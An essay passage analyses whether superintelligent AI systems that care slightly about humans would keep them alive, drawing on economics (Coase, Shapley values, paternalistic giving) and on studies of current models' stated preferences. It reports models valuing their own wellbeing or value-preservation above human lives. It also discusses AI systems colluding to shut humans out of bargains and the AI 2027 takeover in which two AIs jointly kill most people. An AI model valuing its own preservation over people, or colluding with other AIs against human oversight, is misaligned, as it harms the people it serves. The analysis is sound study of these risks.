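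He thinks that AI systems carrying out a huge industrial expansion may be better placed than human organisations to attend to small priorities. The amounts at stake would also be larger. A trillionth of today's world economy is $100, which is less than it would cost to hold a meeting about how to spend it. But a trillionth of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars is a tenth of a star, and a system that manages a galaxy would presumably notice that. The objection has more force early on, when the systems are busy and have few resources, and when the decisions that determine whether people survive may already be under way.

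### Do more systems make enough care more likely?

So far every system has had the same α. If some AI systems care about people and others don't, it might seem safer to have many of them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this argument in a draft paper about whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single system would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would advocate for humanity, and the paper argues that people may survive if those advocates form a critical mass or if humans can join a coalition.

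Suppose there are twenty systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of caring enough to keep people alive without the others' help. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one does.

That calculation assumes that the twenty systems' values are independent. If all twenty came from the same training process, they would probably share whatever values it produced, and either all of them would care or none would. The chance that any of them cares would then stay near 10%, however many copies there were. In an intermediate case, where four developers each train one model and run five copies of it, the chance that at least one model cares is about 34%.

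The caring system also needs enough resources. Suppose each system holds a twentieth of all resources, and those that care have the same small α. If they coordinate, three spend three times as much on people as one would. (If they don't coordinate, free-riding keeps the total at roughly what one would spend alone.) How much independence helps then depends on how many caring systems it takes to provide what people need.

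| Caring systems needed, out of 20 | Chance if their values are independent | Chance if they all share the same values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 10% |

In both columns, an average of two systems out of twenty care. Independence makes it likely that some systems care and very unlikely that most do. That is good for people if they need little, because one or two caring systems can then provide all of it. If people need half of what twenty caring systems would provide, they are far better off when a single draw decides whether all the systems care or none do.

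Christiano's numbers fall into the first row. A single system with an α of a millionth and a twentieth of all resources would spend 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the total on people, which is fifty times the upper estimate of what preserving Earth would take. So someone who accepts his numbers and thinks AI systems will have different values has good reason to prefer many systems to one. This advantage comes from the chance that one system cares much more about people than the others do, not from agreements among the systems. It also assumes that the systems that don't care leave the caring one alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that long-lasting conflict among AI systems could make a world with many of them more dangerous for people than a world with one.

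### What researchers have measured in current models

Researchers have tried to find out what today's AI systems prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state it would prefer. They also swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

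They used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. They treated each utility as a bell curve, so a model whose answers vary can still have an overall ranking. The chance that the model picks one outcome over another depends on how far apart the two curves' averages are relative to the curves' spread.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also worked out exchange rates between outcomes. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

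A ranking like that is weak evidence about whether people would survive. An AI system that considered itself a million times as important as a person could still give people much more than a billionth of its resources, and the optimistic argument doesn't require AI systems to put people first.

The study's more relevant finding is that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable. The researchers suspect this is because developers train on much of the same text. This similarity counts against treating twenty systems as twenty independent chances. The evidence is not conclusive, because models could agree about most of the 500 outcomes and still differ in how much they would give up for people.

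Mazeika and colleagues also tested patience by offering a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so the distant future keeps considerable weight. Even on this curve, delaying a payoff that is a thousand years away by another month reduces its value by about one part in twelve thousand, which is still about eighty thousand times the upper estimate for preserving Earth. But we shouldn't expect answers about a few thousand dollars to predict how an AI system would plan the settlement of space.

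#### Do the preferences hold up?

The exchange rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. A critic who reran part of the study suspected that the models interpreted the question as being about which piece of news they would rather hear. When each option also stated who would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika replied that letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much closer to 1. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (Arctotherium, 2025) used a similar method on newer models and found only one model that valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex.

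Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's preferences stay the same when its task changes. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The broad order of preferences was nearly the same across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was about two and a half times the lowest. Preferences about human life and the model's own preservation were among the least stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI system's values above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the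 other settings.

α concerns how much of its own resources a system would give up. These studies don't measure that, because a model that chooses between two descriptions gives up nothing. If they did, an error of two and a half times would be trivial, since the plausible values of α differ by factors of millions.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for a connection between what models choose and what they will work for. Seven newer models again showed consistent preferences, and the estimated utilities predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. In each prompt, the researchers promised that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

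Promising the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake favoured the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the judges favoured the result about 77% of the time, so the models were able to do better. They also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so what was at stake could sometimes affect their work.

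Other studies suggest that models' choices are a better guide than their answers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict how they would play the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model kept for itself, which is the quantity closest to α because a player who keeps less leaves more for others or the environment.

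Some evidence suggests that models will work harder for certain causes. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist at a task that leads to a donation depends on who will receive it. A similar experiment could vary how much work the donation takes and find the point at which a model gives up. That would measure what today's models will do for people more directly than asking them to choose between descriptions, but we still would not know what a system would do with a galaxy.

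## Would the AI systems pay for what humans need?

The calculations so far combine everything the AI systems spend on humans into one number, G, regardless of its use. But a thousand units could go toward a city or vaults of brain scans, and an AI system that cares about humans might want either. The AI systems could therefore agree to spend several times the amount required to meet human needs and still not meet them.

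### Five things the systems might buy

The table orders five goods by how much they leave humans. The last column gives a concern about humans that each good would fully satisfy.

| Good | What humans have | Concern it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Stored brain scans | Nothing, unless someone revives them | That no record of humans is lost |
| Uploads | Experiences, in a simulation that others run | That human minds go on existing |
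| People in a shelter | Bodies, food and medicine | That the species does not die out |
| A preserved Earth | Also their homes, landscapes and customs | That humans go on living as they did |
| A self-governing society with room to grow | All of these, and the power to change them | That humans get what they would choose |

A system with any of these concerns would give up resources for humans, so its α is above zero. But a system that wants only a record of humans gains nothing by reviving anyone.

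The better goods need not take up too many resources, either. If AI systems owned a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, one star for humans would be 10⁻²⁰ of the total, far below even the lowest estimates of what it would take to spare people while the systems expand. A system that could easily spare the star but stores brain scans instead does so because it prefers to.

Suppose the ten systems from the earlier example, each with an α of 0.001, care only about keeping a record of humanity, and a vault holding a scan of every person's brain takes one unit to build. Without coordination, they build about 100 vaults. With perfect coordination, they build 1,000, scattered so that no accident can destroy them all. Ending free-riding makes the record much safer but does not help people who want to stay alive.

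### Giving people what they want, or something in particular

A grandmother who gives her grandson $50 may want him to have whatever he likes best. Or she may want him to learn the violin, and pay for lessons. Economists treat these as different preferences and call the second one paternalistic. In Gary Becker's 1981 model of the family, parents care how well off their children are by the children's own standards. *Paternalistic preferences, interpersonal transfers and reciprocity* (1994) builds on an extension by Robert Pollak, in which parents also care directly about how much of certain goods their children consume.

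The two kinds of giver differ in whether they are happy to give cash. According to *Milton Friedman's spending matrix revisited* (2025), a voluntary gift that the recipient may spend freely suits both sides, although the recipient may spend it less carefully than money he earned. The grandmother who wants her grandson to play the violin won't be content to give him cash, because he might buy a skateboard.

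Economists also use the term "merit goods", which goes back to Richard Musgrave's work in 1959. Musgrave (2018) writes in *Merit Goods* that the term has no agreed application, but that it may cover cases where charity or political redistribution imposes the donors' preferences on recipients.

Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, give an example with equal numbers of rich and poor people. Each rich person has an income of 525, and each poor person has 100. There are two goods, which we can call housing and everything else, and each costs 1 per unit. Everyone values the two goods equally for their own use, but the rich also care slightly about how much housing the poor have. If society gives a rich person's welfare twice the weight of a poor person's, the efficient outcome is to tax each rich person 125 and give each poor person 125 units of housing. The poor then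 spend their own 100 on everything else. If they received 125 in cash instead, they would split their 225 evenly and buy only 112.5 units of housing.

In the MIT lecture slides *Redistribution*, Finkelstein (2024) calls this result "optimal over-provision". The poor get more housing than they would choose, but the outcome is still efficient because the wishes of the rich count too.

The poor lose very little here, since they want housing themselves and the rich care about it only slightly. They would be equally well off with about 123.6 in cash. But the arrangement works only if the poor cannot resell the housing, because otherwise each would sell 12.5 units. So a paternalistic giver has a reason to control what recipients do with a gift. AI systems that wanted people to live in shelters would have the same reason to stop them from trading away their places.

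### When a larger budget buys more of the wrong thing

The loss is greater when givers and recipients want very different things. Suppose that the ten AI systems divide their spending on humans between protection, such as shelters and medicine, and resources that humans control. Write β for the share that a system wants to put under human control. In the model, α ln G becomes

α[(1 − β) ln P + β ln C],

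where P is spending on protection and C is what humans control. The two weights still add up to α, so perfectly coordinated systems spend αW on humans in total, as before, and humans control βαW of it.

Suppose that humans would flourish with 100 units of protection and 100 units under their own control. That is 200 units, or 0.0002 of all resources, and the coordinated systems spend 1,000. By the earlier reckoning, this need falls in the middle range, where coordination rescues people. But if β is 0.01, the spending divides like this:

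| Total spending on humans | Protection | Under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 198 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |

Humans get almost ten times the protection they need but only a tenth of the control they need. The systems would have to care ten times as much (α = 0.01) for humans to control 100 units, and protection would then take 9,900. If β were zero, no budget would be large enough. Yet if the systems gave humans the original 1,000 units as cash, humans could buy everything they needed and have 800 units left.

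A system that wants humans to have what they want would give them the cash. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2006) argues that if concern for others respects their own preferences, we should add up only the value that each person places on a good for themselves. Systems with this kind of concern would choose between a shelter and a preserved Earth by finding out which one people would rather have.

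### Which kind of givers are people?

AI systems learn from human conduct, so how people give matters. Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, let people donate to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient would have paid something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price, so he would have preferred the money. Donors who could give only patches gave 40% more on average than those who could give only money. When donors could give both, over 90% of donations came as patches. The pattern held when the experimenters used food stamps instead of money, or exercise instead of patches.

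So the donors were most generous with the thing the recipient valued less. AI systems of this kind could have both a high α and a low β.

Governments also often provide goods and services rather than cash. By Currie and Gahvari's count, schooling, medical care and other in-kind benefits made up about 93% of what the main American public programmes spent on children in 2002. They conclude that paternalism and donors' concern about what recipients consume are the leading explanations for in-kind programmes overall.

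Giving goods isn't always paternalistic, though. In a study of India's public food programme that Finkelstein describes, fewer households met a minimum calorie intake when the price of rice rose. Unlike a fixed sum of money, a ration of rice protects a family from that. AI systems might likewise build people a habitat because people couldn't build one as good with the same resources.

Some people also restrict others' choices without giving them anything. In an experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants decided which payments, and on which dates, other participants could choose from. They often ruled out impatient choices, believing that this helped, even though they could have offered advice instead. The best explanation was that they wanted other people's choices to match their own aspirations.

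This is evidence against assuming that AI systems that learn concern for others from people would care about what those others want. However, the paternalism in these studies is mild. A smoker might not buy nicotine patches himself, but being given them isn't a disaster for him.

### An efficient agreement to sedate people

AI systems with different concerns would have to compromise on what to buy, and the compromise can be worse for humans than either concern would suggest. Suppose one AI system values the number of living humans and another values their average self-reported contentment on a scale of 0 to 10. The systems have together set aside 1,000 units for humans. A hundred people already live freely in a town, which takes 10 units per person.

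| Way of life | Units per person | People | Reported contentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free life in the town | 10 | 100 | 7 |
| Bare shelter | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Shelter with sedatives | 1.25 | 800 | 9 |

The first system would most like the bare shelter, and the second would most like the sedatives. Both prefer the sedatives to the town, which would have fewer people and lower reported contentment. No efficient agreement will pay for the town, however much bargaining power each system has, because both would gain by switching to the sedatives.

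If each system's score is the logarithm of what it values, and the two have equal bargaining power, they will choose the option with the highest product of number of people and contentment. That product is 700 for the town, 2,000 for the bare shelter and 7,200 for the sedatives. The systems therefore sedate the hundred townspeople, leaving them awake enough to answer a survey, and raise 700 more people to join them. If the first system had much more bargaining power, they would leave some people unsedated to house more, and the unsedated people would report a contentment of 2.

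With a budget of 10,000 units, there would be 8,000 sedated people. The outcome would change if the systems valued something else. For example, a third system that valued people living freely would get some of the budget for the town if it had enough bargaining power.

### How many ways of caring would be good for humans?

Soares and Christiano also disagree about what a slightly caring AI system would do for people. Soares uses "pseudokindness" for what Christiano calls kindness, because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. He argues that an AI system could satisfy the preferences of weak agents in many ways, few of which would leave humans well off.

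An AI system might grant people's wishes in a way that left only the most careful people alive and well. It would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up, and whether to follow what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Because of these choices, Soares conceded only that a trillionth of an AI system's resources could be enough if the system used it in precisely the right way.

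Yudkowsky and Soares extend the list in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book. An AI system might build a small habitable world for people and satisfy their spiteful desires as well as their loving ones. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might upload everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first people to master the simulation could then become its permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions, and don't expect AI systems to care about humans even this much.

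Yudkowsky and Soares also challenge what α stands for. They argue that a system with *some* human values is different from one that has all of our concern for ourselves but gives it a small weight. They imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever.

Values can also interfere with each other. People who want to conserve nature might still remove its most painful parasites if they could, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that an AI system might have unusual preferences about humans because they were so prominent in its training, though he doubts that such preferences will be a large factor. He counts changing people into something totally different without their informed consent as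 effectively killing them.

#### Christiano's cows

Christiano replies that human concern for weaker creatures is usually nothing like this. People care, a little, that actual cows get what they want, and don't just have a taste for cows that some highly optimised cow-shaped object would satisfy better. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, most people will try something else. In practice, people respect others' preferences partly by letting them run their own affairs, which doesn't require a theory of what the others would want after long reflection.

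He thinks that AI systems that learn from people may turn out similar, and that it is misleading to call this sort of concern a narrow target.

Soares answers that the creatures might not object to the help. Their preferences may be inconsistent, so they could approve each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. For instance, teenagers with foolish philosophies might commit to them permanently if given the power. Another participant in the discussion asked why a helper worried about this wouldn't leave the creatures alone. That is a good question, since an AI system that knew it might do harm could hold back.

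The discussion led Soares to give somewhat more weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI system would keep people alive and warp them to suit its preferences, rather than kill them. That outcome would be little better for people who want to go on being themselves.

An AI system's concern for existing people might not survive long reflection. One critic of Christiano compares it to the concern people once had for gods in the sky and the spirits that make plants grow, which faded because people stopped believing that these beings existed. A superintelligence might come to see "what humans want" as an equally confused idea. Others reply that a system with anything like kindness would foresee this danger and steer its own development to stay kind.

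Christiano's example of the cows shows that it is possible to care about what a weaker creature wants. But the experiments on giving show that even people helping other people often prefer to choose the gift themselves. That usually does little harm because donors and recipients have so much in common. A donor who chooses patches over cash shares most of the smoker's other values and knows without being told that the smoker would also like to keep his memories. Yudkowsky and Soares think people overlook this shared background when they imagine an AI system that cares a little. How much of this background AI systems pick up from people probably matters more than the size of α.

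### The office workers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about how AI development could go, illustrates the problem. In one of its two endings, an American AI system and a Chinese one have different goals, neither of which is what people intended. They agree to support each other against humans and design a joint successor, Consensus-1. Its official goal is for both countries to flourish, but it actually carries out a compromise between the two AI systems.

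In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone, because humans are in the way of its factories. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 there are bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices all day, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything.

The creatures are there because they satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI system whose goals Consensus-1 partly inherited. Agent-4 worked for an AI company and had a strong drive to produce impressive research. The scenario doesn't explain where the desire for approval came from, but a system trained on human approval could plausibly acquire one. Creatures bred to approve would satisfy that desire better than real people would.

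The story shows how two AI systems could coordinate successfully and spend resources on something close to humans, while humans themselves got only the brain scans, the first good in the table. It is not evidence that any of this will happen.

### Needs that spending cannot meet

Before the killing starts in *AI 2027*, people have almost everything money can buy. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and those who no longer work collect a luxurious basic income. Leaders and managers keep their roles, but mostly as a charade. According to the scenario, humans last had a plausible chance of controlling their own future in December 2027, more than two years before the takeover.

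These people lack work that anyone depends on, and the AI systems couldn't buy it for them, even if they paid every manager a salary and supplied a staff.

The humans also lack control over their own lives. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) models someone who decides whether another person may choose between two options. The decider puts a weight φ, between 0 and 1, on her own preference, and the model treats the other person's freedom only as a means to an end. If φ is zero, the decider is as unpaternalistic as the model allows. If she also already knows which option the other person would pick, she can hand it over without letting them choose, and nothing is lost by the model's standard. But a woman who wants to choose her own career loses something when an AI system assigns her a career, even if it is the one she would have chosen.

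An AI system could instead value people making their own choices, and leave those choices to them. This would take restraint more than resources. A system that overrules people can do so just as easily with ten times the resources.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that superintelligent systems could manage the world without taking decisions away from weaker minds, just as the laws of physics govern every detail of a human body without coercing anyone's will. This is a fair reply to the claim that people could have no freedom at all in a world run by AI systems. If the systems chose not to interfere, people could decide where to live, whom to marry and how to govern their towns.

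But the essay also predicts that humanity would stay within the resources the systems allot to it. People could vote on how to use their star, but they would need the systems' permission to settle a second one.

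## Why do humans' own interests not enter the bargain?

People who need the AI systems' permission to settle a second star may want the star far more than the systems want to keep it. Their wishes affect the outcome only if they influence one of the parties who have to agree. An agreement is efficient only for the parties whose interests are counted, so the outcome depends heavily on who those parties are.

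On the unlit lane, the four households stopped at one lamp because a second would cost $300 a year and was worth only $160 to them. Suppose the nurse who walks home at three in the morning would pay $150 a year for the second lamp. It would then be worth $310 in total, so the households and the nurse could all gain by putting it up. Stopping at one lamp is efficient only if the nurse's interests are left out.

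A party has standing in a bargain if the others have to count its interests in their own right, not only because one of them cares about it. In every calculation so far, only the AI systems have had standing. Giving humans standing by adding them to the sum can achieve surprisingly little.

### Humans who can offer only 5 units

The habitat that the twenty AI systems declined to build takes 100 units, and together they value it at 60. Suppose humans would give up 1,000 units for it if they had them, but they own only 5. If the humans join the bargain and offer all 5, the parties can raise only 65 units, and the habitat remains unbuilt.

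A valuation measures what a party would give up, and nobody can give up more than they have. The humans have only 5 units, so their valuation is 5, however badly they need somewhere to live. Leaving the habitat unbuilt is efficient even when their valuation is included, because the total is still 35 units short of the cost.

If humans owned 50 units, the total would be 110, and everyone could gain from building the habitat. An agreement that ignored humans would then waste an opportunity, as the households did with the second lamp. Standing helps people who have something to contribute, but for people who own almost nothing, what they have a right to before the bargaining starts matters much more.

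### The same habitat with a right attached

Now suppose the habitat already exists and people live in it. The AI systems could take it apart and recover all 100 units. They would lose something worth 60 to them, so their net gain would be 40.

If humans have no right to the habitat, they can only offer the systems their 5 units to leave it alone. Clearing it is worth 40 to the systems, so they clear it. If humans instead have an entitlement to the habitat, meaning an enforced right that others must buy, the systems would pay at most 40 for it. Humans would not sell it for less than 1,000, so the habitat stays.

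| Who has the right | What the other side can offer | What it would take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 5 | 40 | The systems clear the habitat |
| Humans | 40 | 1,000 | The habitat stays |

Both results are efficient, even when humans are counted. Once the habitat is gone, rebuilding it would take 100 units, and the parties would give only 65. While the habitat stands and humans hold the right to it, there is no payment that both sides would accept. The two rows have the same preferences, resources and bargaining skill, and differ only in who holds the right.

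The AI systems in the second row may own whole galaxies, so they could easily pay 1,000 units. They don't, because the site is worth only 40 units more to them cleared than occupied. The humans in the first row would give everything they have for the habitat, but they have only 5 units.

### Coase's neighbours

This result may surprise anyone who has heard that efficient bargaining makes the starting rights irrelevant. That idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. His paper *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) discusses an English lawsuit of 1879. A London confectioner had used two large mortars for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, and the court gave the doctor the right to stop it.

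Coase argues that if the neighbours could bargain at no cost, the court's decision would not affect whether the mortars kept running. Suppose the mortars add £100 a year to the confectioner's income and take £60 from the doctor's (the figures are invented). If the doctor has the right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him £80 to put up with the noise, and both gain. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor would pay at most £60 to stop it, which is less than the £100 the confectioner would lose. The mortars run either way, and the court decides only whether the confectioner has to pay.

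Other economists turned this argument into the "Coase theorem", which has dozens of conflicting versions. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) sets out a two-part version that he considers valid. First, rational parties who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever has the rights at the start. Second, they will use them in the *same* way regardless of who starts with the rights only under extra conditions, one of which is that nobody is too poor to express how much they value something.

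The doctor and the confectioner meet that condition, because each can pay up to the amount of income he stands to lose. The humans in the habitat don't meet it, because they value the habitat at two hundred times what they own. The first part of the theorem therefore holds for them, but the second fails. Coase later wrote that such effects of wealth are normally small enough to ignore, but a humanity with almost no share of the world's resources is far from the normal case. Medema also objects that a theorem can't depend on what is normally true.

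Nobody would lend humans the money, because living well in the habitat does not produce 100 units that they could use to repay a lender. A poor confectioner, by contrast, can borrow to pay the doctor if bargaining costs nothing, because his mortars will earn more than enough to repay the loan. Medema points out that borrowing works when the parties bargain over wealth and is much harder when they bargain over something of purely personal value.

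#### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Economists also call a party's valuation its willingness to pay. Its willingness to accept is the least it would take to give up something it already has. The two are about the same for a loaf of bread, but for the habitat, willingness to pay is 5 and willingness to accept is 1,000.

Medema's survey also covers two reasons for the gap besides poverty: people tend to value a thing more once they own it, and some things have no close substitutes. A person who sells a loaf can buy another, but people who sold the only place where they could live well would have nowhere to spend the proceeds. Some would refuse any price, which would make the gap infinite.

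The result of a benefit-cost analysis of the habitat therefore depends on which question the analyst asks. An analyst who asks what humans would pay to keep it will recommend clearing it, and one who asks what payment they would accept to leave will recommend keeping it. The two disagree because they make different assumptions about whose habitat it is, not because either has made an error.

#### Bargaining cannot settle whose it is

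The AI systems would harm humans by clearing the habitat, but in Coase's view the humans also harm the systems by staying, since the systems lose the use of 40 units. The mortars disturbed the doctor's work, for example, but they would have disturbed nobody if he had built his consulting room elsewhere. Coase regards all such conflicts as reciprocal, so he thinks the problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

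That rule is sensible for two tradesmen whose losses are both losses of income. But if we measure the seriousness of a harm by what the victim would pay to avoid it, losing their home counts as a harm of 5 units to the humans, and losing the site counts as a harm of 40 to the systems.

Coase also observes that parties can't trade rights until someone has established who holds them. So a perfect bargain among AI systems starts from a division of rights that the bargain did not produce. If that division gives everything to the systems, perfect bargaining will lead them to use it all very well by their own standards.

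The economist Jack Hirshleifer, whom Medema quotes, compares the Coase theorem, that people never pass up a chance to cooperate for mutual gain, with what he calls Machiavelli's theorem, that no one ever passes up a chance to gain by exploiting someone else. He considers both partly true. We have assumed that the Coase theorem is fully true among the AI systems. Machiavelli's theorem could still apply to their dealings with humans, who could lose even their 5 units if the systems wanted to take them and nothing prevented it.

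### A game with two AI systems and humanity

The habitat example shows what a right is worth to humans. A three-party game can show what humans would get from taking part in the bargain and from having something to offer.

Suppose AI systems A and B can each secure 30 units alone, or a total of 100 units together. Humans can secure nothing alone and add nothing to any group they join. How should the parties divide the 100 units?

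In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed that each party should get the average of what it adds to the total, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join. This average is called the party's Shapley value. If A joins before B, A adds 30. If A joins after B, A raises the total from 30 to 100 and so adds 70. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A's average is 50, as is B's. Humans add nothing in any order, so their Shapley value is 0.

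The core is a different standard. It rules out every division that some group could improve on by walking away and dealing only among its own members. If humans got even 1 unit, A and B would have 99 between them, and they could walk away and have 100. So the core also gives humans 0. (It says much less about the two systems, since A can get anything from 30 to 70.)

Humans might still receive something, because A and B may care about them. If both systems give human welfare a weight of 0.001, as in the ten-system example, they will together spend 0.1 of their 100 units on humans. That amount is a gift from the systems' shares, and humans can still claim nothing for themselves.

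#### If humans have something to offer

Suppose instead that humans add 6 units to any group that contains an AI system, perhaps because they know things about Earth that the systems don't. Humans add nothing if they join first, which happens in a third of the possible joining orders, and they add 6 units otherwise. Their Shapley value is therefore two thirds of 6, or 4 units. But their share can be anything from 0 to 6 units in the core, so two systems that bargain hard could still give them nothing.

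Now suppose the systems can build a machine that does the humans' work at a cost of 1 unit. Any group with an AI system can then get the benefit of the work without the humans, so including them adds only the 1 unit saved on the machine, instead of 6. Their Shapley value falls to 2/3 because they are easier to replace, even though the work is worth as much as before.

Soares expects this to happen in full. He argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI system will stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't ask for payment. Horses were very useful until there were cars. Their numbers then collapsed, and he thinks the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them.

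One reader objected that Soares leaves out the value humans might have for trade and science, which could matter when survival takes such a small share of resources. The game partly supports this objection. Humans' Shapley value is two thirds of a unit out of 106, or about 0.6% of the total, which is millions of times the upper estimate of what preserving Earth would take. But the Shapley value is only a proposal for fair division, and the systems don't have to adopt it. If humans' contribution stays at 1 unit while the AI economy grows a billionfold, their share also shrinks by the same factor.

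#### If humans have a veto

Finally, suppose humans again add nothing, but an agreement takes effect only if all three parties sign. Without an agreement, A gets 30 units, B gets 30 and humans get nothing. An agreement produces 100 units, 40 more than the total without one. If the three split this gain equally, each gets about 13.3 units more than it would without an agreement.

| Rule | A | B | Humans |
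|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, humans add nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Core, humans add nothing | 30 to 70 | 30 to 70 | 0 |
| Shapley value, humans add 6 | 51 | 51 | 4 |
| Shapley value, a machine can replace humans | 52.7 | 52.7 | 0.7 |
| Everyone has a veto, equal split of the gain | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

Humans do best in the last row, where they contribute nothing but get 13.3 units because A and B need their consent. A and B have no reason to give humans this veto, since each system would get 50 units without it and 43.3 with it. Systems that coordinate well will notice this and sign a contract that leaves humans out.

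### Why humans might have no seat

Some people hope to stay in control of powerful AI systems by playing them off against each other. If the systems' goals conflict with ours, they probably conflict with one another too, so one system might side with humans if we offered it enough. Critics of this plan reply that the systems can make deals with each other that they cannot make with us.

Part of the argument is that very capable AI systems may be able to predict one another by looking at how they themselves reason. Good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions, whereas people who reason badly do so in different ways. The systems could therefore settle on a joint plan without discussing it. Similarly, two old friends whom the police question separately may each guess what alibi the other will give. Humans may be in the position of a third man who barely knows the friends. His story doesn't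 match theirs, so he ends up in trouble, even though they may have nothing against him.

Humans would also struggle to take part if the systems decided to merge their goals by building a joint successor. Each party to that deal needs to check that the successor will give its goals the promised weight. An AI system that can write out its own goals precisely could do this, but humans have no precise statement of what they value to check the successor against. One of the systems could write one for them, but they would have to trust that it was right. The system would also have little reason to offer, since each extra party leaves less for the others.

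The argument holds even without such exotic methods. Suppose humans offer system A a good deal, and A promises an answer at next week's meeting. Before then, A and B exchange a million messages. To win a concession on another matter, A tells B about the offer. B works out what the humans are planning and makes A a better offer. By the time the humans return, their proposal is out of date. Parties who talk to each other constantly have many more chances to defend their interests than a party who gets ten minutes a week.

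These are good reasons to expect humans to be poor negotiators among AI systems. But the point about verification is a weaker explanation than it seems for why humans would get nothing. People who can't tell whether a stranger is trustworthy can still trade by paying on the spot, and humans could sell the systems their 6 units' worth of knowledge that way. They could not safely buy a promise about the future, such as leaving the habitat standing for a thousand years. Verification also hardly matters if humans have nothing the systems want.

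The assumption of perfect coordination sets aside the question of whether AI systems would collude at all. In practice they might not, depending on how people deploy them. Many AI services handle one request at a time and keep no memory of it, and a system that spends a few milliseconds evaluating a treatment plan has little opportunity to conspire.

#### Could some of the systems side with humans?

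A stronger reply is that the argument assumes all the AI systems are equally indifferent to people. If some of them partly share human values, those shared values could lead them to form a coalition around human welfare, and the indifferent systems might have to form a coalition against it. Humans would then have allies in the bargaining even if they took no part in it themselves.

The three-party game shows that a single committed ally could be enough to give humans a share. Suppose humans contribute nothing of their own, but A commits to signing only agreements that humans also sign. A and B can no longer secure 100 units without humans. They are back to securing 30 each, so humans now add 40 units if they join last. Humans join last in a third of the orders, so their Shapley value rises from 0 to 13.3, the same as if everyone had a veto.

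However, A's own share falls from 50 to 43.3, a loss of more than an eighth. A system with a weight of 0.001 on human welfare would never accept that. It would rather sign without humans and give them a small gift. So the reply works if at least one powerful system cares a great deal about people, or cares specifically that they have a say. The hopeful inference assumes only that every system cares slightly, so the reply does not support it.

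### Creatures of inferior strength

David Hume describes a similar situation in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among people, so much weaker in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but would not, properly speaking, owe them justice.

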